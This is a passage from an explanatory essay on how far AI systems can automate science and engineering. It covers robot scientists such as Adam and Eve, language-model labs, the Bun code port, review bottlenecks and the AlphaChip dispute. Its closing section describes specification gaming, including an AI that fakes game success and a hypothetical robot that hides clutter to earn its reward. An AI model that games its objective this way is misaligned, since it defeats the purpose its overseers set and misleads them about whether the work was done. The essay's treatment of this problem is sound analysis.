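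A proof checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem is worth having. Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, into 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to do this with a team, says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Witten calls the Yang-Mills proof an important milestone but doubts that it will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory.

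The Riemann proof is useful even before anyone understands it, because many published results assume the hypothesis and a proof makes all of them theorems. But mathematicians also hoped that a solution would reveal new ideas about the primes. Nobody has learned those ideas from the machine yet, so Norelli would not yet count the proof as knowledge, but people have begun to extract them. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods. The Clay Institute will wait at least two years after formal publication, and for general acceptance among mathematicians, before it considers awarding the prize.

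These results are strong evidence for premise 4 in mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence they require does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. One reason to take this seriously is that attempts are easier to verify in mathematics. One of the independent checkers went through the whole Riemann proof in 28 minutes, so a system can learn quickly and reliably that an attempt has failed. Most sciences, including battery research, have to rely on physical experiments, which are slower and noisier.

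## Running experiments, and how far thought can replace them

Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative. An artificial scientist therefore has to choose its experiments well, and it would gain a great deal from being able to work out some results without running the experiments.

### Choosing the next experiment

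King wants experiments that separate the competing hypotheses. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley gave this idea a precise form. It measures uncertainty in bits. If there are two hypotheses and one of them has probability p, then

uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. An experiment is worth what it can be expected to remove:

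expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty afterwards.

The average weights each possible result by its probability.

Before measuring its second pellet, the battery group considered a good crystal and an artefact equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The chance of another high reading was 90% with a good crystal and 30% with an artefact, or 60% overall. A high reading would raise the probability of a good crystal to 75% and leave 0.81 bits of uncertainty. A low reading, with a 40% chance, would reduce that probability to 12.5% and leave 0.54 bits. The average, weighted by the chance of each reading, is 0.70 bits, so the group could expect to gain 0.30 bits of information from the measurement.

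The table compares this with two other experiments. Nuclear magnetic resonance can track the movement of lithium ions inside the crystal, so the pellet's shape hardly affects the measurement.

| Experiment | Chance of a high reading if the crystal is good | Chance if the first reading was an artefact | Expected gain in bits | Days | Bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the same pellet again | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
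| Measure a second pellet | 90% | 30% | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Follow the ions by magnetic resonance | 95% | 5% | 0.71 | 4 | 0.18 |

Repeating the measurement is quick, but it can't distinguish the two hypotheses because both predict the same result. Magnetic resonance gives the most information, but the experiment with the second pellet gives more per day.

The more hypotheses there are, the more experiments a scientist can avoid by choosing carefully which to run. An experiment with two possible results yields at most one bit of information, so identifying the correct one of 16 equally likely hypotheses takes at least four experiments. Testing the hypotheses one at a time might take 15.

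The method has two weaknesses. A machine that looks only one step ahead can overlook two experiments that are uninformative separately but decisive together. The calculation also covers only the hypotheses already on the list, as Bayes' theorem does. If moisture in the sample caused the strange reading and is not on the list, the group may become very confident in a wrong answer.

### Adam and the yeast genes

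King's group built its first robot scientist to choose experiments in a similar way, and tested it on a problem biologists had already solved. The robot's task, according to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, was to rediscover what certain genes do when yeast makes three amino acids. The robot had eight strains of yeast, each lacking one gene, and nine nutrients that it could add singly or in pairs. That made 45 combinations for each strain, or 360 possible experiments.

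The robot could test four strains every two days, so running every experiment would have taken more than 180 days. In simulations, well-chosen experiments solved most of the genes in five rounds, or ten days.

The program chose experiments to minimise the expected total cost of reaching an answer, because the most expensive nutrient cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that in real experiments this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The strategy was "competitive with human performance", which is a much weaker result than the hundredfold saving over random choice.

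Adam, which the group put into service at the end of 2005, worked on questions that biologists had not answered. Yeast carries out some reactions for which biologists know the enzyme but not the gene that codes for it. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, call these locally orphan enzymes and describe how Adam looked for their genes:

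1. It searched its model of yeast metabolism for an enzyme without a gene.
2. It looked up genes that code for the same enzyme in other organisms.
3. It searched the yeast genome for similar sequences.
4. It turned each close match into a hypothesis that this yeast gene codes for this enzyme.

Adam then used its model to deduce that, if the hypothesis was true, yeast without the gene should have trouble with one reaction. Certain nutrients should therefore change its growth more than that of ordinary yeast. Adam tested this by growing both strains with and without one of these nutrients. If the nutrient helped both strains equally, the result would give no information about the gene.

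Adam could start up to 1,000 such experiments a day, and a typical one ran for four days. The robot tracked growth by measuring how cloudy each culture became. According to *Machine vs USPTO*, an article in the photonics trade press, Adam made 6,657,024 of these measurements.

Adam proposed 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The researchers verified three of the 12 with manual experiments and found evidence for another six in the literature. Those six findings were therefore less new than they first appeared, though the existing evidence makes them more credible.

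One finding was that three different genes code for the same enzyme. Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords* explains that this enzyme is important for making the amino acid lysine. The overlap may explain why biologists had missed such genes. When one is absent, the others can do part of its work, so growth changes only slightly. Detecting such small changes takes many repeated measurements, a task well suited to a robot.

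Adam also reached a conclusion that was wrong or at least unreliable. It predicted that a gene called YIL033C codes for glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, and the results of tests with 11 nutrients were consistent with this. But the gene is known to code for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could also explain the growth seen in the tests. Adam couldn't consider this explanation because its model didn't include such regulators. Sparkes and colleagues note that the gene may have both functions.

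People supplied the yeast strains and materials, and *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* says that they intervened in the cycle only for maintenance and restocking. But before the cycle began, people had chosen the problem, built the model and corrected it where they noticed conflicts with a database. Sparkes and colleagues did not consider their robots cost-effective compared with human scientists. They also conceded that a person notices a flawed or misplaced plastic plate more easily than a robot does.

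The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams replied to the Adam work in a 2009 letter to *Science*, *Machines Fall Short of Revolutionary Science*. They thought a machine might contribute to normal science, the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for work within an accepted framework, but saw no way for it to replace the framework. Adam is not evidence against their view, because it filled gaps in a model of metabolism that biologists had already built.

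### Eve and the self-driving laboratory

King's second robot, Eve, instead looks for compounds that might become drugs. It can succeed without explaining why a compound works.

A conventional screen tests every compound in a library, but the robot Eve was designed to stop early. It begins with an ordinary screen and, once it has found enough active compounds, retests them at several concentrations. It then fits a statistical model that links chemical structure to activity, uses the model to pick untested compounds, tests them and updates the model. Eve could screen more than 10,000 compounds a day, and its first library held 14,400.

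Testing a compound that resembles known hits is more likely to produce another hit, but testing an unusual one may improve the model more. Maximising information gain means choosing the unusual compound, though a laboratory with a small budget may prefer the likely hit.

*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, the main paper on Eve, uses an economic model to argue that selecting compounds this way is cheaper than screening them all. The saving depends on the cost of each test and the value of any drug missed. Eve also uses yeast cells to test several conditions at once, such as whether a compound blocks a parasite's enzyme but spares the human version.

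Eve found that TNP-470, a compound developed to treat cancer, strongly inhibits an enzyme that the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* needs. *Genesis* (2024), by King's group, considers a later result Eve's most significant discovery: triclosan, an antimicrobial in some toothpastes, inhibits the same enzyme in two malaria parasites, including drug-resistant forms. Blocking an enzyme in an assay is an early step in drug development, and most compounds that do so never become medicines.

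King regards Eve as the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review, describes a laboratory that improved an enzyme test in 2021 after trying only 7% of the possible combinations of settings. In a 2022 case, a Japanese robot looked for better conditions for turning stem cells into retinal cells. Testing 143 conditions took 111 days because the cells needed weeks to develop.

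### Language models in the laboratory

Adam's hypotheses all had the same form, which its makers had written into the program. A language model can turn a much wider range of hypotheses into experimental plans. In September 2026, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced that King's group there had given Eve this ability.

Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, used older methods to form hypotheses and GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to plan the tests. A logic program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns, and a statistical model connected the patterns to measurements of amino acids in 4,678 strains. Together they produced 1,933 hypotheses, including one that cells with less arginine tolerate caffeine better. For each selected hypothesis, one GPT-4o agent wrote several test plans, a second picked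 the best, and a third converted it into a form that the laboratory's software could check and carry out.

Each experiment exposed yeast to a stress, such as caffeine, and added a nutrient to test whether the two together changed growth by more than their separate effects would predict. Caffeine alone reduced growth by 53.4%, and arginine alone reduced it slightly. Together they reduced it by a further 19.0% for each millimole of arginine per litre. The system also chose a second nutrient for each test as a negative control, to check whether any nutrient would have the same effect.

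| Nutrient and stress | Predicted resistance to the stress | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower, and the control had a smaller effect |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower, but glutamate did not build up in the cells |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher, and much higher with the control |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower, and equally so with the control |
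| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | Little effect |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Little effect |
| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline, formic acid | Lower | No decrease in data already collected |

Three of the nine predictions were right about growth: arginine with caffeine, glutamate with spermine, and aminoadipate with formic acid. The glutamate and spermine result leaves the proposed mechanism in doubt, because the cells were supposed to accumulate glutamate and did not.

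The aminoadipate result is the best example of a complete loop. The system had wrongly predicted that glutamate would make formic acid more harmful. A statistical model then searched the measurements from that failed experiment for substances associated with better growth, and aminoadipate ranked highest among those the laboratory had in stock. The next experiment confirmed a partial protective effect. But aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to the cells on their own, so the apparent protection may arise partly because growth could not fall much further.

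People prepared stock solutions, occasionally moved plates, carried files between non-networked machines, and reviewed every plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needed no intellectual input except its scope and limits. Those limits were narrow, since it tested nutrients against stresses in one species. The language models also struggled with hypotheses that combined several conditions. In Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, King says that people remain essential for setting priorities, judging wider significance and overseeing ethics.

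In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported giving GPT-5 a larger laboratory and a simpler goal, to lower the cost of making a protein. The model designed mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the machinery of cells but without living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds, and the model used each round's results to design the next. The best mixture cut the cost of producing one fluorescent protein by 40% compared with the previous best method. People still handled reagents and improved the protocols. The work resembles Eve's more than Adam's, because reaching its goal did not require an explanation.

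According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one asked their AI system to choose a promising research question. The system combined Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, a platform that controls Molecule.one's robotic laboratory. It proposed forming carbon-carbon bonds, which are useful in making drugs, by removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule and combining several steps in a single reaction vessel.

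The system planned 384 reactions in 30 minutes, but most failed to give the desired result. Chemists found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions. The project took 31 days and produced 52 compounds. Of these, 39 had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, though they may not be new to science. The method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative, but nobody has yet shown that it works on an industrial scale.

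The contrast between 30 minutes and 31 days shows how little of such a project now consists of planning. The chemists used their knowledge to fix a plan that the machine had rated good enough to run. A system that had learned from the failures alone might have needed many more reactions.

### Hypotheses that people tested

Other systems leave the laboratory work to people. In Google's Co-Scientist, built on Gemini, a person states the goal and several agents propose hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in debates and refine the winners. *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems* lists the system's main reported results as existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and hypotheses about how bacteria resist antibiotics. Scientists chose some of the suggested leukaemia drugs to test on cells in the laboratory, and some of those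 worked.

The antibiotic work began as a test of Co-Scientist. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Their unpublished answer was that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into different bacteria. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days.

A 2023 paper by the group, which the system had access to, had already suggested that the DNA might take tails from viruses. The system still had to select that clue and extend it to many species. But comparing its two days with the group's years of work is misleading, because those years included the experiments that produced the clue and those that proved the answer.

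Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers more of the loop. It proposed treating dry age-related macular degeneration by helping cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and suggested drugs to test. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round. This led to ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity and used the results to suggest how the drug might work. The experiments were on cells, so they do not show that ripasudil helps patients.

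In a commentary reported by Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento points out that the confirmed hypotheses from both systems mostly recombine facts already in the literature. That is also true of Swanson's fish oil hypothesis, which nevertheless helped patients. Recombining known facts makes the systems less original, but it doesn't make their hypotheses less useful.

### Disputed discoveries

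A machine that runs experiments must also interpret the results correctly. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixes powders, heats them in furnaces and identifies the products by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays reveals how the atoms are arranged. If a recipe fails, the software tries another. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as new.

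In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), a group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. The main problem was disorder, the random mixing of similar metals within a crystal. Computer predictions usually give each metal its own place, but similar metals often mix in a hot furnace, and many of the mixed versions were already known. The group thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably such known materials.

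An ordered crystal and its disordered version can produce very similar X-ray patterns. When they do, even a close fit to the predicted pattern gives little information about which one the furnace made. The A-Lab's software checked for the ordered compound, so it could accept a good fit without testing for the disordered one. Adam had made the same kind of mistake when its model left out regulators.

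Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully, but maintained that the laboratory had met its aim of showing that a machine can plan and carry out syntheses. Both sides can be right, because the robots did make powders without people at the bench. But the claim of discovery depended on interpreting those powders, which was the weakest part of the system's work.

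Anthropic said on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported, but there is a dispute over who made the discovery. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The enzyme system could be real and important whichever account is right, but the claim about artificial scientists depends on how much Claude contributed beyond what the Copenhagen group had given it. A complete record of prompts, files and replies could help settle this. King's group keeps such records for the updated Eve, including every query to the language model and every failed hypothesis.

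### How much a reasoner can infer from little data

People use only part of the information in their data, so a better reasoner might need fewer experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, makes an extreme version of this argument in his story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the stars begin to flash coded pictures sent by beings who run our universe as a simulation. Years pass between pictures, so people have time to study each one thoroughly, and they infer the physics of the outer world from very few. The people represent an AI and the slow beings outside represent us.

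Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it would not necessarily favour it.

Some arithmetic supports him. Twenty bits are enough to single out one hypothesis among a million, and a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels contains up to 10,000 bits. Reasoning can also eliminate a hypothesis without any new data. Galileo showed that the old idea that heavier bodies fall faster contradicts itself by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster than both.

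Most hypotheses in science are consistent, however, and only data can decide between consistent hypotheses. Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion in their predictions for a falling apple. Three frames of ordinary video cover about a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple released from rest falls about two centimetres. The two theories disagree about that distance by less than the width of an atom. A webcam therefore gives even the most intelligent observer essentially no information about which theory is right. This does not refute Yudkowsky, who claims only that the machine would think of relativity as a hypothesis. The machine would still need a better instrument to test it.

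Biology raises a further difficulty because many of its facts are accidents of evolution. Reasoning from the laws of physics would not reveal that yeast has three genes for one step in making lysine. Someone had to sequence the yeast genome before Adam could form the hypothesis.

A superintelligence could simulate some of what it cannot observe, but exact simulation quickly becomes impossible on ordinary computers as the number of particles grows. In quantum mechanics, describing 50 particles that can each be in two states generally takes 2⁵⁰ numbers, about 10¹⁵, and each additional particle doubles the total. Approximations take much less computation, but someone has to check them against experiments to know where they fail.

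AlphaFold gives some support to each side. It predicts the structure of most proteins without simulating how they fold, and it spares biologists many experiments that used to take months or years. But it could learn to do this only because biologists had already spent decades determining well over 100,000 structures by experiment.

A machine may also lack practical skill. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded with published instructions alone. Those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. The builders did not always know which details mattered, so they could not have written them all down. A machine could acquire such skill by practising or by watching people at work, but practising involves running experiments.

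These replies are compatible with a weaker version of Yudkowsky's argument, that a better reasoner could learn more from existing data before asking for new data. The agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied often ignored evidence they had gathered, and human scientists overlook evidence too.

### A limit on speed

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input when the other inputs stay the same. An extra aeroplane, for example, does little for an air force that has no pilots. Amodei asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence" and lists other things that limit progress. Cells and animals take time to grow, data may not exist, some systems are too complex to predict, and people and laws impose delays. In particle physics, for example, he thinks a superintelligence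 might mainly help by speeding up the construction of a larger accelerator.

One can calculate how much such limits matter. Suppose experiments take a share e of a project's time and thinking takes the rest. If better choices divide the time spent on experiments by k, and thinking becomes s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (e/k + (1 − e)/s).

The time spent on experiments limits the speedup from faster thinking, an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If experiments take 60% of a project's time and thinking becomes instantaneous, the project still takes 60% as long as before, so it is about 1.7 times as fast. If better choices also cut experiment time to a fifth, the project takes 12% as long and is about 8 times as fast.

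| Share of time spent on experiments | Speed of thinking | Experiments needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 times as fast | As many as before | 1.6 |
| 60% | Instantaneous | As many as before | 1.7 |
| 60% | 10 times as fast | A fifth | 6.3 |
| 60% | Instantaneous | A fifth | 8.3 |
| 90% | Instantaneous | As many as before | 1.1 |
| 90% | Instantaneous | A fifth | 5.6 |

Once thinking is fast, speeding it up further hardly helps. Most of the gain comes from needing fewer experiments, but the assumed fivefold reduction relative to human scientists is unproven. In simulation, King's first robot needed about ten days where exhaustive testing would have taken 180, an 18-fold reduction. The laboratory that tried 7% of the combinations achieved a 14-fold reduction. But both figures compare the machine with testing everything, and competent scientists don't work that way. Compared with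 people, the robot's strategy was only competitive.

Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up. If experiments now take 60% of the time, they would have to take a sixth as long to achieve this, even if thinking were instantaneous. He believes that intelligence will gradually provide ways round the other limits, such as new laboratory tests that predict what would happen in people.

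Running experiments in parallel can also save time. Molecule.one's robots could carry out hundreds of reactions in one series because no reaction depended on another's result. A laboratory can't do this when each result determines the next experiment, and adding laboratories doesn't make cells grow faster.

Clinical trials are the hardest experiments to shorten. Doctors sometimes measure an early sign of success instead of waiting for the outcome that matters to patients, but the sign can mislead them. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The reasoning was plausible and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but researchers discovered only by comparing the drugs with a placebo that more of the patients who took them died.

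Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Trials of better drugs would therefore be smaller and can recruit their patients sooner, but a side effect that takes five years to appear would still take five years to detect.

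## Designing and building things that work

Drug trials are slow partly because they have to show what a drug does in people generally. Engineers often need to know much less. The battery group does not need to know why its ceramic conducts lithium ions so well. The group can build a cell with it if it conducts well enough at every temperature the battery will reach, and if it doesn't, a different material may work.

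Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, explains the difference between science and engineering in his book *Radical Abundance* (2013). In extracts published in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*, he writes that scientists look for one correct theory, so if they have several plausible ones, all but one must be wrong. Engineers look for a design that works, and several may. One failed prediction can refute a theory, but engineers can fail any number of times and still prove a concept by building one working machine. In a passage in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, he adds that a universal theory is a claim about all physical systems, while a design involves only the claim that a certain system can exist.

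Suppose an engineer has three designs that each have a 50% chance of working and fail independently. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and a fourth such design raises it to about 94%. By contrast, a fourth hypothesis about why the ceramic conducts would only give the group another explanation that could be wrong.

Engineers can also choose which facts to rely on. Drexler imagines a prediction that may be off by 10% for reasons nobody understands. A scientist would want to find the reasons, but an engineer can simply add a 50% margin of safety.

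An artificial engineer may therefore be easier to build than an artificial scientist. It could work mostly with established knowledge, which language models have plenty of, and it would rarely have to invent a concept or decide between rival explanations. A customer would usually choose the problem, and Bisht and colleagues consider choosing problems one of the hardest parts of science to automate.

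### Where the advantage ends

Drexler's argument depends on conditions that he states in another set of extracts on Farnam Street. Engineers can predict how a system will behave if they understand its parts, leave margins for error, and divide it into modules that have little effect on each other.

A new material fails the first condition. The battery group's ceramic might conduct well in a pellet and still ruin a cell, because thin filaments of lithium can grow through a solid electrolyte and short-circuit the cell. The group can avoid this risk by using a familiar material, but then it gives up the better battery.

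Parts can also affect each other in unexpected ways. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and 1,000 parts form 499,500. Dividing a design into modules reduces the number of pairs that matter, but only if the designers have noticed every way one module can disturb another. In 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in a wind of about 65 km/h. Its designers had allowed for the steady push of much stronger winds, but had not considered how the moving deck and the air would interact, so they could not design around the problem.

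Manufacture is another obstacle, because a design can be physically possible even if nobody has the tools to build it. An example from Drexler's own field is the molecular machines he has described, which would build products atom by atom. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the physicist Richard Jones accepts that sophisticated machines of this size are possible in principle, because living cells contain them, but he considers how to make them in practice an open question.

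Safety certification requires something like the scientist's claim about all cases. One successful flight shows that an aircraft can fly, but an aviation authority wants to know that every aircraft of that type will be safe in all the conditions it permits. Authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures are random, showing this with 95% confidence by flight tests alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. Manufacturers therefore combine analysis, tests of components and backup systems into a safety case. A machine could prepare much of that case, but officials have to decide whether to accept it.

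### The design cycle

Engineers usually go through the same stages several times. The table applies them to a battery cell.

| Stage | Example | What a reasoner needs besides itself |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Store enough energy, survive 1,000 charges, stay below a set price | A customer who can settle what the request leaves open |
| Candidate designs | Combinations of electrolyte, electrodes and thickness | Software and reference works |
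| Analysis or simulation | Predicted voltage, heat and stress | Software, and measured properties of the materials |
| Prototype | Ten cells built by hand | A workshop or a robotic laboratory |
| Test | Charging, heating and crushing the cells | Test equipment, and for a commercial product often a regulator |
| Revision | A thicker electrolyte, because two cells short-circuited | Software, until the next prototype |

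An AGI with simulation software can run thousands of rounds of design and testing in a night, but a round that includes a physical prototype may take weeks. In software engineering, the product is a program, so the same computer can write, build and test it. AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms this way, and language models have since written, built and tested much larger programs.

### A million lines in eleven days

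Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a programming language in which programmers mostly have to release memory themselves. Forgetting to do so wastes memory, and releasing the same memory twice can crash the program. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects code with many of these mistakes.

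In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code to Rust in May 2026. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was testing his employer's product.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. He tried the guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing copies saw only the change, with instructions to assume it was wrong. When errors kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions that produced the code instead of repairing the code by hand.

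The first complete draft did not run. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Two days after the first full round of tests, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the code. At Anthropic's list prices, the work would have cost around $165,000.

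Sumner counts 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step sat inside a safety check that Zig runs in every version of a program. Rust leaves this kind of check out of the version that users receive, so the step disappeared too. The new Bun also fixes 128 faults in the old one. In a test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes.

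In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) objects that the tests had let many bugs through in the Zig version, so passing them doesn't show that a million lines nobody reviewed are correct. He adds that some of the improvements, such as the smaller program file, came from work that Sumner's team could have done in Zig. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but his point about the tests is sound, because passing them shows only that the new program does what they check. Sumner says he read a lot of the code himself, but at 500 lines an hour, reading all of it would take a person a working year.

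Heavy use has also tested the Rust version. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has run on it since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), a software developer, inspected his copy of Claude Code and found the new version number and the names of 563 Rust files. The first stable release of the Rust version, *Bun 1.4*, followed in August.

The port is strong evidence that agents can carry out a large engineering job to a precise requirement, but much weaker evidence that they can work out the requirement. The old Bun already defined almost everything the new one should do, and on one system the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Willison quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who thinks that objecting to this understates the achievement, since any team that can build checks like these can use AI in the same way. But few projects start with a working copy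 of what they want to build.

### When people cannot read the code fast enough

Sumner's project was exceptional. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary work. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of finished pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is added.

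By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The typical request also nearly doubled in length, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But the company did not assign AI tools at random, so other changes may account for some of the increase. He et al.'s main estimate, which compares developers with their colleagues in the same month, attributes a 46% increase to AI. Two stricter methods gave about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

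The number of requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company coped by having people review a smaller share of requests, down from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company dropped much of its human review, so review did not stop it from reaching its goal. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That measure would not detect code that works now but will be hard to modify in three years, and He and colleagues note that their measures also miss defects and outages. The gains were concentrated in newer code. In repositories from before 2022, the increase was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

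### Designs for the physical world

A computer designed working hardware long before language models. In 2006 NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites flew with an antenna shaped like a bent paper clip. An evolutionary program had produced it by varying candidate shapes, simulating them and keeping the best. When the planned orbit changed, the team evolved a new shape in about a month. Engineers built and measured the antenna before launch, but they did not need a theory of why that shape worked.

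Language models have had mixed results with such problems. In *LLMs for Engineering* (2025), Toby Simonds connected several models to a rocket simulator and asked them to design rockets that would reach a given altitude or land at a given spot. The models knew a lot about engineering but used the simulation results poorly when revising their designs, and they stopped improving before they matched human experts. A small model outperformed the experts after training on the task by trial and error. The general models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, and the designs were tested in a simulator rather than in flight.

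A long-running dispute about AI in physical engineering concerns chip layout. A chip contains large blocks, such as memories, and their positions affect its speed, its power consumption and how easily wires can connect them. Placing the blocks well can take experts weeks. In 2021, a Google team reported in *Nature* that a program, later named AlphaChip, could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat human ones. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on estimates of wire length, component density and wiring congestion. Over many attempts, it learns to produce layouts that score well.

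A group at the University of California, San Diego, tested AlphaChip in 2023 and found it weaker than the *Nature* paper had claimed. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a reply to the group and to another critic, Igor Markov, argues that the group had crippled the method. According to the reply, the group skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other chips, used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, stopped training early and tested on older chip technology. In one case from the *Nature* paper, AlphaChip took 48 hours without pre-training to approach the result it could reach in six hours with it.

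The San Diego group then repeated its study in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised). They started from the pre-trained version that Google released in 2024, used 256 processes, doubled the recommended training and added newer chip technology. Human layouts were still better, and so were those produced by simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes, keeps the improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. Both needed far less computing. Cheng and colleagues add that as of November 2025 Google had not released all the data and code needed to reproduce the original results.

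Goldie and colleagues report that three generations of Google's AI chips have used AlphaChip layouts, for 10, 15 and then 25 blocks, and that *Nature* investigated the complaints and upheld the paper. In Drexler's terms, the chips prove the engineering claim that working designs of this kind exist, but not the scientific claim that AlphaChip beats other methods, which needs a fair comparison. Goldie and colleagues say their internal comparisons favour AlphaChip, but outsiders cannot check them. The chip-design researcher Patrick Madden told Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public benchmarks itself if the program works. On the public evidence, the critics have the better case about the comparison.

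### Meeting the test but not the need

Specification gaming occurs when a system satisfies the stated requirement in a way that defeats its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one, a program playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game to fake success. The paper illustrates the general problem with a hypothetical household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter. The robot may learn to push things under tables and into the wrong cupboards, because the reward doesn't distinguish hidden clutter from a tidy house.

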